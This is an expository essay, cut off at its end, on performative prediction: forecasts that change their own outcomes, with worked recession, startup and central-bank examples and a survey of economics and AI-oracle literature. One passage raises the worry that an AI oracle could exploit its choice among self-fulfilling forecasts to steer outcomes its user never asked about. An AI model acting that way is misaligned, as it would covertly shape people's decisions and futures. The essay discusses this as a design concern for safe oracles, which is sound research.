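# What a "fundamentals-only" forecast means when the forecast itself changes the outcome

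## How a published forecast changes what it forecasts

In machine learning, prediction that influences the outcome it predicts is called performative prediction. Sociologists, economists and philosophers argued about the effect for decades before machine-learning researchers took it up. It can occur wherever people can read a forecast that concerns their own behaviour, so a forecast can affect elections, bank failures, prices and road traffic, but not eclipses.

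A published forecast can also change the chance of a recession. Levmore points out in *Capital Markets and Oracles* (2026) that if the Federal Reserve Board predicts a recession, firms build fewer factories, which makes a recession more likely even if none would otherwise have come. Suppose a reporter asks the Board's chief economist for next year's chance of a recession "based only on fundamentals". In economics, fundamentals are variables, such as technology, preferences and policy, that affect outcomes other than by changing what people expect. Variables called sunspots affect outcomes only because people expect them to. The economist knows that the chance is 10 percent if nobody publishes a forecast, and that each percentage point in a published forecast discourages enough investment to add 0.6 of a point to the chance.

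If she publishes 10 percent, which leaves out her own influence, the chance rises to 16 percent once newspapers print it, so her forecast is too low. If she publishes 25 percent, the chance rises to 25 percent and her forecast is correct, but 15 of those percentage points exist only because she published it. Telling her to stick to the facts does not help her choose between the two, because her forecast becomes one of the facts once she publishes it.

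### The reaction function

The reaction function R(p) gives the outcome, or the probability of the event, that results when a forecaster publishes the number p. The no-forecast baseline, a, is the outcome when nobody publishes a forecast. A forecast is self-consistent if it is still right after publication, so that R(p) = p. Mathematicians call such a p a fixed point of R. The slope R'(p) measures how sensitive the outcome is to small changes in the published number.

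In the recession example, R(p) = 10 + 0.6p, in percent, so the baseline is 10 and the slope is a constant 0.6. A self-consistent forecast must satisfy p = 10 + 0.6p, and the only solution is p = 25. Of that 25%, 10 percentage points come from the baseline and 0.6 × 25 = 15 come from the forecast itself.

The second part depends heavily on how strongly firms react to the forecast. With a slope of s in place of 0.6, the self-consistent forecast is 10/(1 − s) percent. If the slope rises to 0.9, the forecast rises from 25 percent to 100, a certain recession, with no change in the baseline. If the slope falls to 0.3, perhaps because firms only half believe the Board, the forecast falls to about 14 percent.

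In this example silence happens to have the same effect as an announcement of zero, since R(0) = 10. That need not hold elsewhere. Silence is not a number, and people may react to it in their own way, so anyone describing a case has to state a separately from R. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, uses a different straight line, in which the probability drifts from the baseline towards the forecast by a fixed share α:

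R(p) = αp + (1 − α)a

Here publishing a leaves the probability at a, so the baseline is self-consistent. As long as α is below 1, it is the only self-consistent forecast. An economist in Chan's world could give the reporter the baseline and still be right the next morning. The baseline is no longer self-consistent when R(a) differs from a, that is, when publishing the baseline moves the probability away from it.

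Sometimes the baseline is hard to define. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, Biggs (2011) considers police who attack an unruly crowd, which then fights back. Biggs thinks it may make no sense to ask whether the crowd was peaceable before the police formed a view of it, and instead compares the outcomes under two police beliefs, reasoning that the crowd would have dispersed had the police shown restraint. That comparison needs two values of R and no value of a, which suggests that R can be well defined when a is not.

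### Private and public forecasts

*The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) distinguishes private predictions, which cannot affect events, from public ones, which can. If no other forecast is in circulation, a private prediction is correct when it equals a, as the economist's 10 percent does. A public prediction p is correct when R(p) = p, and 10 percent is a poor forecast by that test.

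A public forecast can make itself more or less likely to come true. The sociologist Robert Merton coined "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948 for a false belief that prompts behaviour which makes the belief true. In his example of a bank run, some depositors wrongly believe the bank is insolvent and withdraw their money, their withdrawals persuade others, and the bank fails. A self-defeating forecast prompts behaviour that makes the forecast false. Levmore's examples are Jonah, whose prophecy that Nineveh would be destroyed frightened its people into repenting and so saved the city, and a teacher whose warning of failure makes a student study and pass. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the example of a service that predicts light traffic on a route, which leads drivers to switch to it and fill it up.

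When R has a positive slope, a higher forecast produces a higher outcome, as in the bank run, and when the slope is negative, a higher forecast produces a lower one. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, traces the difference to two kinds of people. "Trackers" do what they expect others to do, and a population of them produces bank runs. "Hermits" do the opposite, and a population of them produces the shifting queues of road traffic. He also finds that when everyone is a tracker and the public fully believes the forecaster, a correct public prediction can exist even where a correct private one does not.

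A correct forecast can still exist when people's reaction to it makes the predicted outcome less likely, but its value changes. Chan models an election in which a prediction of near-certain victory keeps the favourite's supporters at home. This moves the probability of winning towards 0.5, and the effect is stronger the closer the forecast is to 0 or 1. Suppose a candidate would win with probability 0.9 without a published forecast. Under Chan's formula, publishing 0.9 cuts her chance to about 0.64, while publishing 0.777 cuts it to 0.777, which makes that forecast correct.

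How strong such effects are in real life is an empirical matter, and hard to settle by watching, because a forecaster who reads the situation well and one who shapes it can have the same record. An experiment can separate them. King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, retell the best-known one, which Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson ran in an elementary school in the 1960s. They gave the pupils an intelligence test, picked about a fifth of them at random, and told the teachers that these children's scores pointed to remarkable intellectual gains in the next eight months. When the children took the test again, those in the chosen group had gained significantly more IQ points than the rest. Since chance alone had picked them, any systematic difference had to come from the forecast. (Later reviewers warned against overstating the size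 of the effect, and Biggs adds that teachers in repeat studies may well have guessed what was going on.)

Outside experiments, the influence is easy to miss. King and Mertens stress that a self-fulfilling forecast gives no error signal, because it turns out true and a person or machine checking it against the outcome finds nothing to investigate. If an economist published a 25 percent chance of recession in many years like the one above, recessions would occur in about a quarter of them. Her record would be excellent, but it would not show that the chance without her forecast was 10 percent.

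### Why a correct public forecast exists

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible with the tools of economic theory and statistics alone. He thought any forecast with enough authority and reach would cause economic activity that invalidated it. Grunberg and Modigliani replied in 1954 with work on prices, as did Herbert Simon with work on election forecasts and the voters who rally to the leader or the underdog. They proved that at least one self-consistent forecast exists if the outcome varies continuously with the published forecast and both lie in the same closed interval, such as 0 to 1.

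Simon's argument, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner redraw, can be shown on a square graph, with the published number along the bottom from 0 to 1 and the outcome up the side from 0 to 1. On the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right, the outcome equals the forecast. The reaction function is an unbroken line from height R(0) on the left edge to height R(1) on the right edge, and it stays within the square. It must start on or above the diagonal, which begins at the bottom corner, and end on or below it, because the diagonal finishes at the top corner. The line therefore has to touch the diagonal somewhere, and wherever it does, R(p) = p.

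R(p) − p is zero or more at p = 0 and zero or less at p = 1. Because it is continuous, it equals zero for some p from 0 to 1, by the intermediate value theorem. The 1954 papers used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends this result to any number of dimensions.

A line that starts above the diagonal and ends below it can cross it any odd number of times, leaving aside lines that only graze the diagonal. The line's slope is below 1 where it crosses downward and above 1 where it crosses back up. Several self-consistent forecasts are therefore possible only if self-fulfilment is strong enough that, over some stretch, the outcome moves by more than the forecast does. A self-defeating reaction allows at most one self-consistent forecast, because a falling line can meet the rising diagonal only once.

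If the chance of an event jumps when the forecast crosses a threshold, there may be no single correct forecast. Suppose a government rescues a bank whenever the published chance of failure reaches 50 percent, and the bank fails with probability 10 percent if rescued and 90 percent if not. Every forecast below 50 percent then leads to a 90 percent chance of failure, and every forecast of 50 percent or more leads to a 10 percent chance, so none is correct. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows that a forecaster can get around such jumps by randomising. If the forecaster tosses a coin each time to choose between 49.9 and 50 percent, the average outcome will be 50 percent, which matches the average forecast almost exactly. But readers learn very little from these forecasts, because the bank's real chance of failure is always either 10 or 90 percent.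 Perdomo proves more generally that forecasts can match outcomes on every continuous test of calibration and still explain none of the variation in those outcomes.

A self-consistent forecast can also exist without the forecaster knowing what it is. Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulties of predicting social events are those of private prediction, which suggests that publication adds little. Palacio-Vera objects that their forecaster has to know the whole of R, including how far the public will believe the forecast, and that each degree of belief has its own self-consistent forecast. The drop from 25 to 14 percent in the recession example, when firms half believe the Board, is an example. He suspects that real forecasters might never learn the self-consistent forecast. Perdomo is more hopeful, because a forecaster who does not know R can publish, watch what happens and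 adjust, and the error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of outcomes observed. That works for repeated events, such as loans or hospital admissions, but helps much less in forecasting a single recession. Uncertainty causes a different problem. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a model of a whole economy a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

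### A startup with three right answers

The recession example can have only one self-consistent forecast because its slope is 0.6 everywhere. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) gives an example with several. A founder asks an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions, how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will also read the answer. The answer affects how hard everyone works and how much money the company receives, so a confident answer helps the company and a bleak one hurts it. Such reliance on a machine is now plausible. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a contest in which a team of the ten best forecasting bots finished 0.26 points per question behind ten professional forecasters, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

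If the oracle publishes 0.1, investors stay away and the company's chance of success is 0.1. If it publishes 0.9, the company attracts money and effort, and its chance is 0.9. A forecast of 0.8 would also be accurate, but it is unstable, because publishing a slightly different number would start a drift away from 0.8. If the oracle publishes nothing, the chance is 0.4.

Heitzig made up a formula with exactly these properties:

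R(p) = p + (p − 0.1)(p − 0.8)(p − 0.9)(−25p/12 − 25/36)

R is the published number p plus a correction. The correction is zero when p is 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9, so these are the self-consistent forecasts. The last bracket is negative for every p between 0 and 1, and its fractions make R rise steadily from 0.05 to 0.95. Between 0.1 and 0.8 the correction is negative, so the company does worse than the oracle forecast. Between 0.8 and 0.9 it does slightly better.

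| Published chance p | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resulting chance R(p) | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.855 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The baseline of 0.4 is not one of the self-consistent forecasts. If an oracle calculated what the chance would be if it published nothing, and then published that figure, the chance would fall to 0.31. Publishing 0.31 instead would not fix the error, because the chance would then be about 0.23.

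The slopes at the three self-consistent values, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, are about 0.49, 1.17 and 0.79. If an oracle mistakenly publishes 0.11 instead of 0.1, the outcome is about 0.105, so it moves only about half as far as the forecast. If the oracle publishes 0.81 instead of 0.8, the outcome is about 0.812, so it moves further than the forecast. Near 0.9, the outcome again moves less than the forecast, but the difference is smaller than near 0.1.

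All three numbers would come true, so the oracle cannot use accuracy to choose between them. Heitzig worries that whichever one it picks, it makes a decision about the founder's company on a basis her question didn't specify, and that a capable system could learn to use that freedom. He proposes that the oracle report a set of values instead of a single number. If the founder tries to specify the basis by asking for a forecast "based only on fundamentals", she could mean any of three things. She may want to know what would happen if nobody published a forecast. She may want the answer that depends least on the forecast, among those that stay right after publication. Or she may want a self-consistent forecast that is stable, meaning that publishing a slightly different number would not make the outcome drift away from it.

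## What economists mean by fundamentals and where a public forecast fits

Economists gave "fundamentals" a fairly exact meaning while debating whether moods and rumours can move an economy of rational people. Cass and Shell (1983), in *Do Sunspots Matter?*, define an economy's fundamentals as its endowments (the goods people start with), preferences and production possibilities. A variable is intrinsic if it affects any of these and extrinsic if it does not. Rain is intrinsic because it changes the harvest, while the colour of a lamp on a trading floor is extrinsic. They call extrinsic variables "sunspots", alluding to the nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons, who thought that the solar cycle affected crops and, through them, trade. Cass and Shell acknowledge that real sunspots are intrinsic if Jevons was right.

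"Do Sunspots Matter?" examines whether an extrinsic variable can change what people end up with when everyone is rational. Its model economy has two goods and two possible states, sunspots and no sunspots. Tastes and endowments are the same in both states, and everyone agrees on the odds. If everyone can trade before knowing whether sunspots will appear, the sunspots have no effect. Consumers dislike risk, so each would prefer the average of two different bundles to a gamble between them, and the economy has enough goods to give everyone that average. If people instead disagree about the odds, they bet against each other, and the sunspots affect what they end up with by determining who wins.

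Sunspots can also matter when everyone agrees on the odds, if some consumers are born too late to join the early trading. Prices may then differ between the two states only because people expect them to. In Cass and Shell's simplest examples, the economy has several equilibria (sets of prices at which all markets clear), and sunspots randomly determine which one occurs. There is also always an equilibrium in which sunspots have no effect.

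A recession probability printed in a newspaper doesn't change anyone's tastes, goods or machinery. By Cass and Shell's definition, it is extrinsic if it affects the economy only through people's expectations. But their distinction doesn't settle which forecast the oracle should give the startup's founder. If the oracle tossed a coin to choose between 0.1 and 0.9, the toss would be a sunspot, but an oracle that always published either one of those numbers would use no extrinsic variable.

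### The minimal state variable solution

Macroeconomic models with rational expectations, in which people forecast as well as the model and their information allow, can often have many solutions because several different expectations would each prove correct. McCallum (1999), in *Roles of the Minimal State Variable Criterion in Rational Expectations Models*, defends a rule he set out in 1983 for choosing one of them, the minimal state variable (MSV) solution. State variables are quantities, fixed earlier or outside the model, that help determine today's outcome. In an MSV solution, the outcome is a linear function of a set of state variables so small that removing any of them would leave no solution valid for all permitted values of the model's parameters.

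In McCallum's main example, people hold less money when they expect prices to rise faster. If the central bank keeps the money supply constant and no shocks occur, one solution is zero inflation. In another, inflation is 1.25 times as high each period as in the last, given the sensitivity of money demand that McCallum uses for illustration. If inflation is 4 percent now, people expect 5 percent next period, so they cut the real value of the money they hold by 4 percent. Since the quantity of money is fixed, prices have to rise by 4 percent. Inflation then rises to 5 percent, 6.25 percent and so on in the same way, and everyone's expectations are correct throughout.

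In this case, no equation in the model links inflation to its past value. Past inflation affects current inflation only because people expect it to, so the MSV criterion excludes the accelerating solution and keeps the one with zero inflation. If the central bank responds to past inflation, past inflation belongs in the model, and two solutions may depend on it. McCallum picks the one in which that dependence would disappear if the bank stopped responding.

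McCallum recommends the MSV criterion as a way of classifying solutions. He separately hypothesises that real economies generally follow the MSV solution, but grants that there are no general theoretical grounds for ruling out the others. Kenneth Froot and Maurice Obstfeld had challenged the criterion with a solution that depends nonlinearly on a single fundamental variable. McCallum answers that only linear solutions qualify, and says he would have included this in his 1983 definition had he realised it was needed. So even in his view, an outcome that depends only on fundamentals may contain a bubble.

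The startup's reaction function is nonlinear, and McCallum notes that nobody has worked out a general version of his criterion for nonlinear models. Still, the criterion is clearly meant to exclude forecasts that depend on unnecessary variables, such as the phase of the moon. It would not help to choose among 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, since none of them depends on such a variable.

### Whether beliefs can be fundamentals

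The macroeconomist Roger Farmer settles such cases differently. In his models, the same preferences and technology are compatible with many outcomes. He selects one by adding a belief function, a rule for how people form expectations from what they observe, and gives it the same standing as preferences and technology. If investors are stubbornly pessimistic about startups, their pessimism is a fact about the world that economists can try to measure. Once they include it, the model yields a single prediction.

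One reply, which draws on McCallum's reason for excluding bubbles, is that investors' gloom affects the company only by shaping their expectations, whereas technology limits what a factory can make whatever its owners expect. If such beliefs count as fundamentals, a forecast "based only on fundamentals" can include the gloom that the founder probably wanted to exclude.

Farmer's approach also works less well when people take their beliefs from the forecast. Suppose the investors believe whatever forecast p the oracle publishes. Their belief function is then "expect p", which is compatible with all three self-consistent forecasts, so the oracle still has to choose among them. The approach can select an outcome only if the investors' beliefs depend on something other than the forecast.

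Still, Farmer has a point about the no-forecast baseline. The startup's chance of 0.4 when the oracle publishes nothing already depends on how investors feel about startups, so a forecaster who ignored all beliefs could not calculate it either. The founder may find it more useful to distinguish the beliefs people would hold anyway from those the forecast causes.

### Adding a forecast to a one-equation model

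Neither Cass and Shell nor McCallum wrote about a forecaster who publishes a number. The following derivation, worked here for illustration, adds one to the simplest possible model:

y = cz + kf

Here y is the outcome, z is a fundamental, c is the strength of its direct effect, f is the published forecast, and k is the strength of people's reaction to the forecast. For a given z, the right-hand side is the reaction function, with slope k. If publishing no forecast again has the same effect as publishing a forecast of zero, the no-forecast baseline is cz.

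If the forecast must be self-consistent, f equals y. Substituting y for f gives y = cz + ky, and so, as long as k is not 1:

y = cz/(1 − k)

Let z measure the strain on banks. Setting z = 5, c = 2 and k = 0.6 reproduces the recession example, with its baseline of 10 percent and its self-consistent forecast of 25 percent. If z rises from 5 to 6, the chance of a recession rises by 2 points, to 12 percent, without a forecast. It rises by 5 points, to 30 percent, with a self-consistent forecast, so the forecast multiplies the effect of z by 2.5.

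This solution passes the MSV test because it is linear in z, it contains no other variable, and without z there would be no solution. An economist who published 25 percent could therefore defend the figure as one that depends only on fundamentals, even though most of it results from her publishing it. The MSV criterion excludes only superfluous variables. McCallum never meant it to remove the effects of expectations, since the people in his inflation model also act on what they expect.

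Real forecasters make mistakes. Let f = y + u, where u is the amount by which the published number misses the eventual outcome. Then y = cz + k(y + u), which gives:

y = (cz + ku)/(1 − k)

With the same numbers and an error of 2 points, the outcome is (10 + 1.2)/0.4, or 28 percent, and the published forecast is 30 percent. The forecast is only 2 points above the outcome, but its error has raised the outcome 3 points above the 25 percent that an error-free forecast would have produced.

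| Strength of reaction k | Effect of z, as a multiple of its effect without a forecast | Change in the outcome for each point of forecast error |
|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 1.43 | 0.43 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9 |

When people react strongly, the forecaster's mistakes matter much more than her track record suggests. At k = 0.9, a recorded error of one point goes with a nine-point shift in the outcome. When k is negative, the forecast dampens the effect of z, and an error pushes the outcome in the opposite direction.

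The forecaster's error, u, is extrinsic in Cass and Shell's sense because it doesn't change tastes, goods or technology. Whether the minimal state variable (MSV) criterion excludes it depends on what the economist includes in the model. If the model includes the equation f = y + u, every solution must include u, so u counts as a state variable. If the model leaves out the forecaster, u is an outside variable that moves the economy only because people pay attention to it.

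The equation also does not specify why people react to the forecast. They may use it to guess what everyone else will do, they may learn something about z from it, or a policy or contract may depend on it. These reasons often occur together, but they have different consequences for what a "fundamentals-only" forecast could be.

### Announcements with no content

A forecast can coordinate people even if it contains no information. Duffy and Fisher (2005), in *Sunspots in the Laboratory*, tested this with small markets of five buyers and five sellers, each of whom could trade two units. Every trader had a high and a low set of values or costs. The high set applied if the market price was 150 or more, and the low set applied otherwise, so high and low prices were both self-fulfilling. Before each of ten trading periods, the experimenters tossed a coin in public and announced either "the forecast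 is high" or "the forecast is low". The traders knew that the announcement depended only on the coin.

In some sessions Duffy and Fisher ran a call market, in which traders submit their orders without seeing other people's and all trades take place at a single price. There the price always matched the announcement, even though a coin toss had determined it. In other sessions they ran a double auction, in which traders see bids and offers as they arrive. *The Power of Sunspots* (Fehr, Heinemann and Llorente-Saguer, 2012) reports that the announcement affected prices in only four of nine such cases, probably because traders who could watch the bidding had better evidence of where the price was going and could try to push it in the direction that suited them.

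The wording of the announcements mattered too. Duffy and Fisher had first run a training phase in which traders saw high and low prices together with the matching announcements. In sessions where the experimenters announced "sunshine" or "rain" without training people to connect these words with prices, the announcements had no effect. For a random signal to affect prices, then, people have to share an understanding of what it would mean for prices, and a published forecast gives them this in plain language.

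Fehr and colleagues obtained the effect without training. Their participants played in pairs, each choosing a number from 0 to 100 and earning more the closer the two numbers were. Every number was equally good if both players chose it, but 50 was the safest choice, and pairs who saw no signal settled on it. When both players saw the same random signal, either 0 or 100, they learned to choose that number almost always. The shared signal had a weaker effect when each player also received a private one. Private signals alone could still influence choices if the two players' signals were similar enough, although in theory players should have ignored them.

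All the matching choices in that game paid the same, so players who had learned to coordinate lost nothing by following the signal. The startup is different, because everyone involved would presumably prefer a 90 percent chance of success to a 10 percent chance. Fehr and colleagues describe another team's experiment, in which three players each chose to "work" or "strike" after a random announcement of one or the other. All three did better if they all worked, and groups tended to move towards working whatever the announcement. But *Are Sunspots Learnable?*, by Arifovic, Evans and Kostyshyna, reports that some groups coordinated on meaningless announcements even though some of the possible outcomes paid less than others, while other groups appeared to settle on the high outcome or the low one. A baseless bleak forecast could therefore hurt a company, but it would not necessarily do so.

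A forecaster can remove a forecast's influence by not publishing it, but this also withholds information unless the forecast has no content, and most real forecasts have some.

### Forecasts that carry information

People usually read a forecast because they think the forecaster knows something about the fundamentals. *Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) studies people who want to act on the fundamentals but also to act as others do. For example, a firm deciding whether to build a factory cares about next year's demand, which depends partly on how many other firms invest.

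In their model each person sees a public estimate of the true state of the economy and a private estimate of their own. Write P for the precision of the public estimate and Q for that of the private one, where precision is one divided by the variance of the error. Each person's best action is a weighted average of two things: their estimate of the true state, with weight 1 − r, and the average action they expect from others, with weight r. In equilibrium, the weight they put on the public estimate is:

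P/(P + (1 − r)Q)

If the estimates are equally precise and nobody cares about matching others (r = 0), the public estimate gets a weight of one half, the weight justified by its accuracy alone. If r = 0.75, it gets 0.8, because people want to match others and know that everyone else has seen it too. Any error in the public estimate therefore shifts the average action by 80 percent of the error's size instead of 50 percent.

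Morris and Shin found that a more precise public estimate always helps if people have no useful private information. If they do have some, a more precise public estimate can do harm, because people neglect what they know privately in order to match what others do. In the model this happens only when P is smaller than (1 − r)(2r − 1)Q. The product (1 − r)(2r − 1) is at most one eighth, at r = 0.75, so private information has to be more than eight times as precise as public information. The economist Lars Svensson thought this condition so unlikely to hold in practice that he titled his reply *Social Value of Public Information: Morris and Shin (2002) Is Actually Pro Transparency, Not Con*. His objection is about whether public information does harm, and it doesn't change the result that people give extra weight to the public estimate.

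This makes it hard to limit a forecast to fundamentals. A firm that reads the recession forecast learns about the strain on banks and also learns what other firms have just read. The Board could try to separate the two by writing to each firm privately, but this would work only if no firm suspected that the others had received the same letter. The no-forecast baseline leaves out the coordination, but it also leaves out what firms would have learned about the banks from a forecast.

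### Forecasts that trigger policies and payments

Suppose a bank lends to thousands of firms under a contract that raises their interest rate by two points whenever the Board's published chance of recession exceeds 20 percent. A forecast of 25 percent then costs these firms money even if nobody at them has read it or believes it. It changes what they can afford, just as a tax would. The published number is therefore intrinsic by the economists' definition, which makes it a fundamental. A forecast of bank failure that triggers a government rescue is a fundamental for the same reason.

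Central banks face a version of this problem if they set policy using other people's forecasts. In *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy*, Bernanke and Woodford (1997) examine the proposal that a central bank should target private-sector inflation forecasts, taken either from professional forecasters or from financial asset prices. The bank would tighten policy when these forecasts were above target. Bernanke and Woodford find that strict targeting, in which the bank always keeps the forecast exactly on target, is typically incompatible with any rational expectations equilibrium.

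The one-equation model roughly shows why. Let y be the gap between inflation and the target, and suppose a shock would add 2 points to inflation if the bank did nothing. The bank responds to the private forecast, so k is negative. If k = −4, the self-consistent forecast is 2/5, or 0.4 points above target. If k = −99, it is 0.02 points above. The forecast never reaches zero, however strong the response, because a forecast of zero would give the bank no reason to act, and inflation would then be 2 points too high. The bank therefore can't use private forecasts to detect the shock if its policy keeps them exactly on target.

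Forecasting errors make this worse. With k = −99, a forecast that is one point higher than the eventual outcome drives inflation 0.97 points below target. The bank has almost cancelled the effect of the shock, but the forecasters' error now pushes inflation off target instead. Bernanke and Woodford conclude that private forecasts may contain useful information, but that a central bank ultimately has to rely on an explicit structural model, which describes how the economy works and responds to policy. A bank with such a model can estimate the shock directly instead of inferring it from a forecast that already reflects the bank's expected reaction.

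They also found that economies are particularly prone to having many equilibria when policy responds to forecasts. McCallum disputes how much this matters. In his version, the bank sets interest rates according to expected inflation, and in the extra equilibria inflation depends on its own past values, which appear nowhere in the equations. The MSV solution has no such dependence, and a strong policy response does no harm in it. If real economies follow the MSV solution, the bank has little reason to worry about the other equilibria. The laboratory evidence only partly supports this hypothesis. Fehr and colleagues' players settled on the safe choice of 50 when they had no signal, but a prominent signal easily led them to choose other numbers. Economists have also asked which equilibria people could learn to reach by trial and error, a test that McCallum thinks usually favours the MSV solution.

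An experiment with supposed AI predictions shows what can happen when a forecast affects people's payoffs and they adapt to it. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, adapted Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory. Box A always contained $1. Box B contained $3 if an AI system was said to have predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing if it was said to have predicted that they would take both. The experimenters had fixed these predictions in advance without using AI. Participants didn't see the prediction before choosing, and their choice couldn't change what was in the boxes, so taking both always earned $1 more than taking only Box B.

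In one study, 201 people played five rounds and learned after each round what the AI had predicted. For about half of them the prediction was always "only Box B", and for the rest it was always "both boxes". In the first group, the share who took only Box B stayed roughly constant. In the second group it fell, and by the last round about 69 percent were taking both boxes. Over the five rounds, the predictions' accuracy across both groups rose from 50.7 to 59.2 percent, although the predictions never changed. The rise came from people learning about the system, but an observer who saw only those two figures might conclude that the system had become better at predicting them.

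Naito and Shirado describe the result as a self-fulfilling prophecy. The prediction decided how much money was in Box B, whereas the announcements in Duffy and Fisher's markets moved people despite having no content. People in the second group earned nothing in any round where they took only Box B, and many may simply have learned to take the certain dollar. Taking both boxes also earned an extra dollar in the first group, whose members did not shift in the same way, but they were already earning at least $3 a round and had less reason to reconsider. The study had no group that played five rounds against a random device with the same fixed outcomes, so it can't show how much of the change depended on people believing that an AI was predicting them.

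The single-round experiments do isolate that belief. In the largest, with 601 participants, about 15 percent took only Box B when they thought a random device had filled it, compared with 42 to 45 percent when they thought an AI had predicted their choice. Participants changed their behaviour without seeing any forecast, just because they believed one existed. So a forecaster who keeps her number secret may still affect the outcome if people know she has one.

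## Forecasting what would happen if nothing were published

The most literal way to forecast from fundamentals alone is to estimate what would happen if no forecast were published and report that figure, the no-forecast baseline a. The baseline is 0.4 for the founder's startup and 10 percent in the case of the Federal Reserve Board's economist.

The startup has three self-consistent forecasts, but only one probability of success if no forecast is published. This baseline doesn't depend on the published number, so an oracle that reports it honestly cannot choose the future it prefers. But the baseline usually stops being accurate once people read it, and it is harder to define than it looks.

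### Observing silence and imposing it

Suppose banks are under strain in one year out of five. Without a forecast, the chance of a recession is 30 percent in a strained year and 5 percent in a calm one, which averages to the baseline of 10 percent. Suppose also that the Board publishes a forecast in every calm year, but in half of the strained years its governors are too nervous to publish one.

A statistician who looks up the years without a forecast will find recessions in 30 percent of them. This is the probability of a recession given that no forecast was published. It is a poor guide to the effect of not publishing, because all of those years were strained, and the strain caused both the lack of a forecast and the recessions.

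To find the effect, the statistician has to imagine that somebody imposes silence from outside, whatever state the banks are in. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation for such an intervention is do(silence), and the calculation is:

P(recession | do(silence)) = 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 5 = 10 percent

The baseline should be the expected outcome given do(no forecast). This equals the expected outcome given that no forecast was observed if the reason for not publishing has nothing to do with the economy. That condition holds when forecasts are withheld at random, as in some proposals for training oracles.

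The distinction between conditioning and intervening also applies to published answers. An oracle that models its own answer as a product of its training might treat that answer as evidence about the startup. Heitzig therefore wants the oracle to treat its answer as an intervention. He adds that the distinction matters only if the oracle models the process that generates its answers. If someone gives it a hypothetical answer and asks what would follow, conditioning and intervening produce the same result.

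An intervention stops the forecaster from drawing conclusions from the silence, but other people can still draw them. If firms have noticed that the Board goes quiet in bad years and don't know that a lottery imposed this year's silence, they will take it as bad news and build fewer factories. The chance of a recession will then be above 10 percent, even though the silence had nothing to do with the banks.

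### What people know and read during the silence

A forecaster who wants to calculate the baseline therefore has to decide what people believe about the missing forecast. They may never have expected one, or they may know that the oracle refused to answer. In Heitzig's mathematics, the oracle can return an empty answer, which he reads as a refusal and therefore as a baseline without information. But a refusal can be informative. Investors who hear that an oracle declined to discuss a company may be warier than investors who have never heard of the oracle. In Naito and Shirado's experiments, people changed their choices because they believed an AI had made a prediction they had not seen.

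People may also rely on an older forecast. If the Board skips its January forecast, October's is still on its website, and other forecasters may keep publishing. The table gives the chance of a recession in several versions of "no forecast from the Board", assuming that firms react to any number they believe as they would to a new one from the Board, so R(p) = 10 + 0.6p.

| What firms go by when the Board is silent | Chance of a recession |
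|---|---|
| Nothing, and they expected no forecast | 10% |
| The Board's last forecast, of 20 percent | 22% |
| A private bank's forecast of 25 percent | 25% |
| A guess that the Board is hiding a forecast of 40 percent | 34% |

Rival forecasters make it difficult to say how much influence one forecast has. Suppose the Board and a private bank both publish 25 percent, and firms would react as strongly to either forecast alone as to both. If only one of them stopped publishing, the chance would stay at 25 percent, so each could truthfully say that its own forecast makes no difference. If both stopped, the chance would fall to 10 percent.

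*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) identifies this problem in its own design for an oracle that predicts what will happen if nobody reads its answer. Suppose that when the answer is hidden, the operators put the same question to a second oracle. The first oracle may then predict a world in which people have read the second one's answer. Let F be the quantity being predicted, and let E₁ and E₂ be the events that the first and second answers stay hidden. The operators want the expected value of F given both E₁ and E₂, but the first oracle gives them its expected value given E₁ alone. The paper's remedy is never to ask the second oracle. The Board has no such remedy, since it cannot stop private banks from publishing.

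Earlier forecasts cause a different difficulty because their effects are already part of the world. If last year's gloomy forecast discouraged firms from building factories, those factories are missing this year whether or not the Board publishes again. Suppose this has raised the baseline from 10 to 12 percent. The economist could report 12 percent, which leaves out only the effect of the forecast she is about to make, or she could try to estimate what the chance would be if the Board had never published anything. The second option requires more guesswork the further back she goes, because without the Board's forecasts, firms might have hired forecasters of their own and other banks might have failed.

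The reporter could get a definite answer by asking for the chance of a recession if the Board skipped its January forecast, explained in advance that a lottery had decided this, and left everything else as it was. But that answer would still include the influence of private forecasts and of the Board's own earlier ones, so few people would call it a figure based only on fundamentals.

### One interest-rate path, several projections

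Central banks have a similar problem because their published projections of inflation and output often assume a particular path for the interest rates they set, such as no change for two years. Critics object that many models in which people look ahead have no unique equilibrium under such an assumption.

*Are central banks' projections meaningful?* (Galí, 2011) describes three ways of constructing projections that avoid this objection. It uses the New Keynesian model, a standard model of monetary policy in which firms adjust their prices only from time to time. All three methods produce the same path of interest rates but different projections for inflation and output. The forecast therefore depends on the policy rule behind the interest rate as well as on the assumed path.

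A much simpler economy shows how this can happen. Suppose lenders always demand an interest rate one percentage point above the inflation they expect next year, and the central bank's rate is 3 percent every year. People must then expect inflation of 2 percent next year, but these assumptions don't determine inflation this year.

Now suppose the bank sets its interest rate at 3 percent when inflation is on target, and raises or lowers it by 1.5 points for each point that inflation is above or below target. The target is 2 percent from next year onwards. Inflation this year equals this year's target, whether that is 2 percent or 4 percent, so the interest rate is 3 percent in either case.

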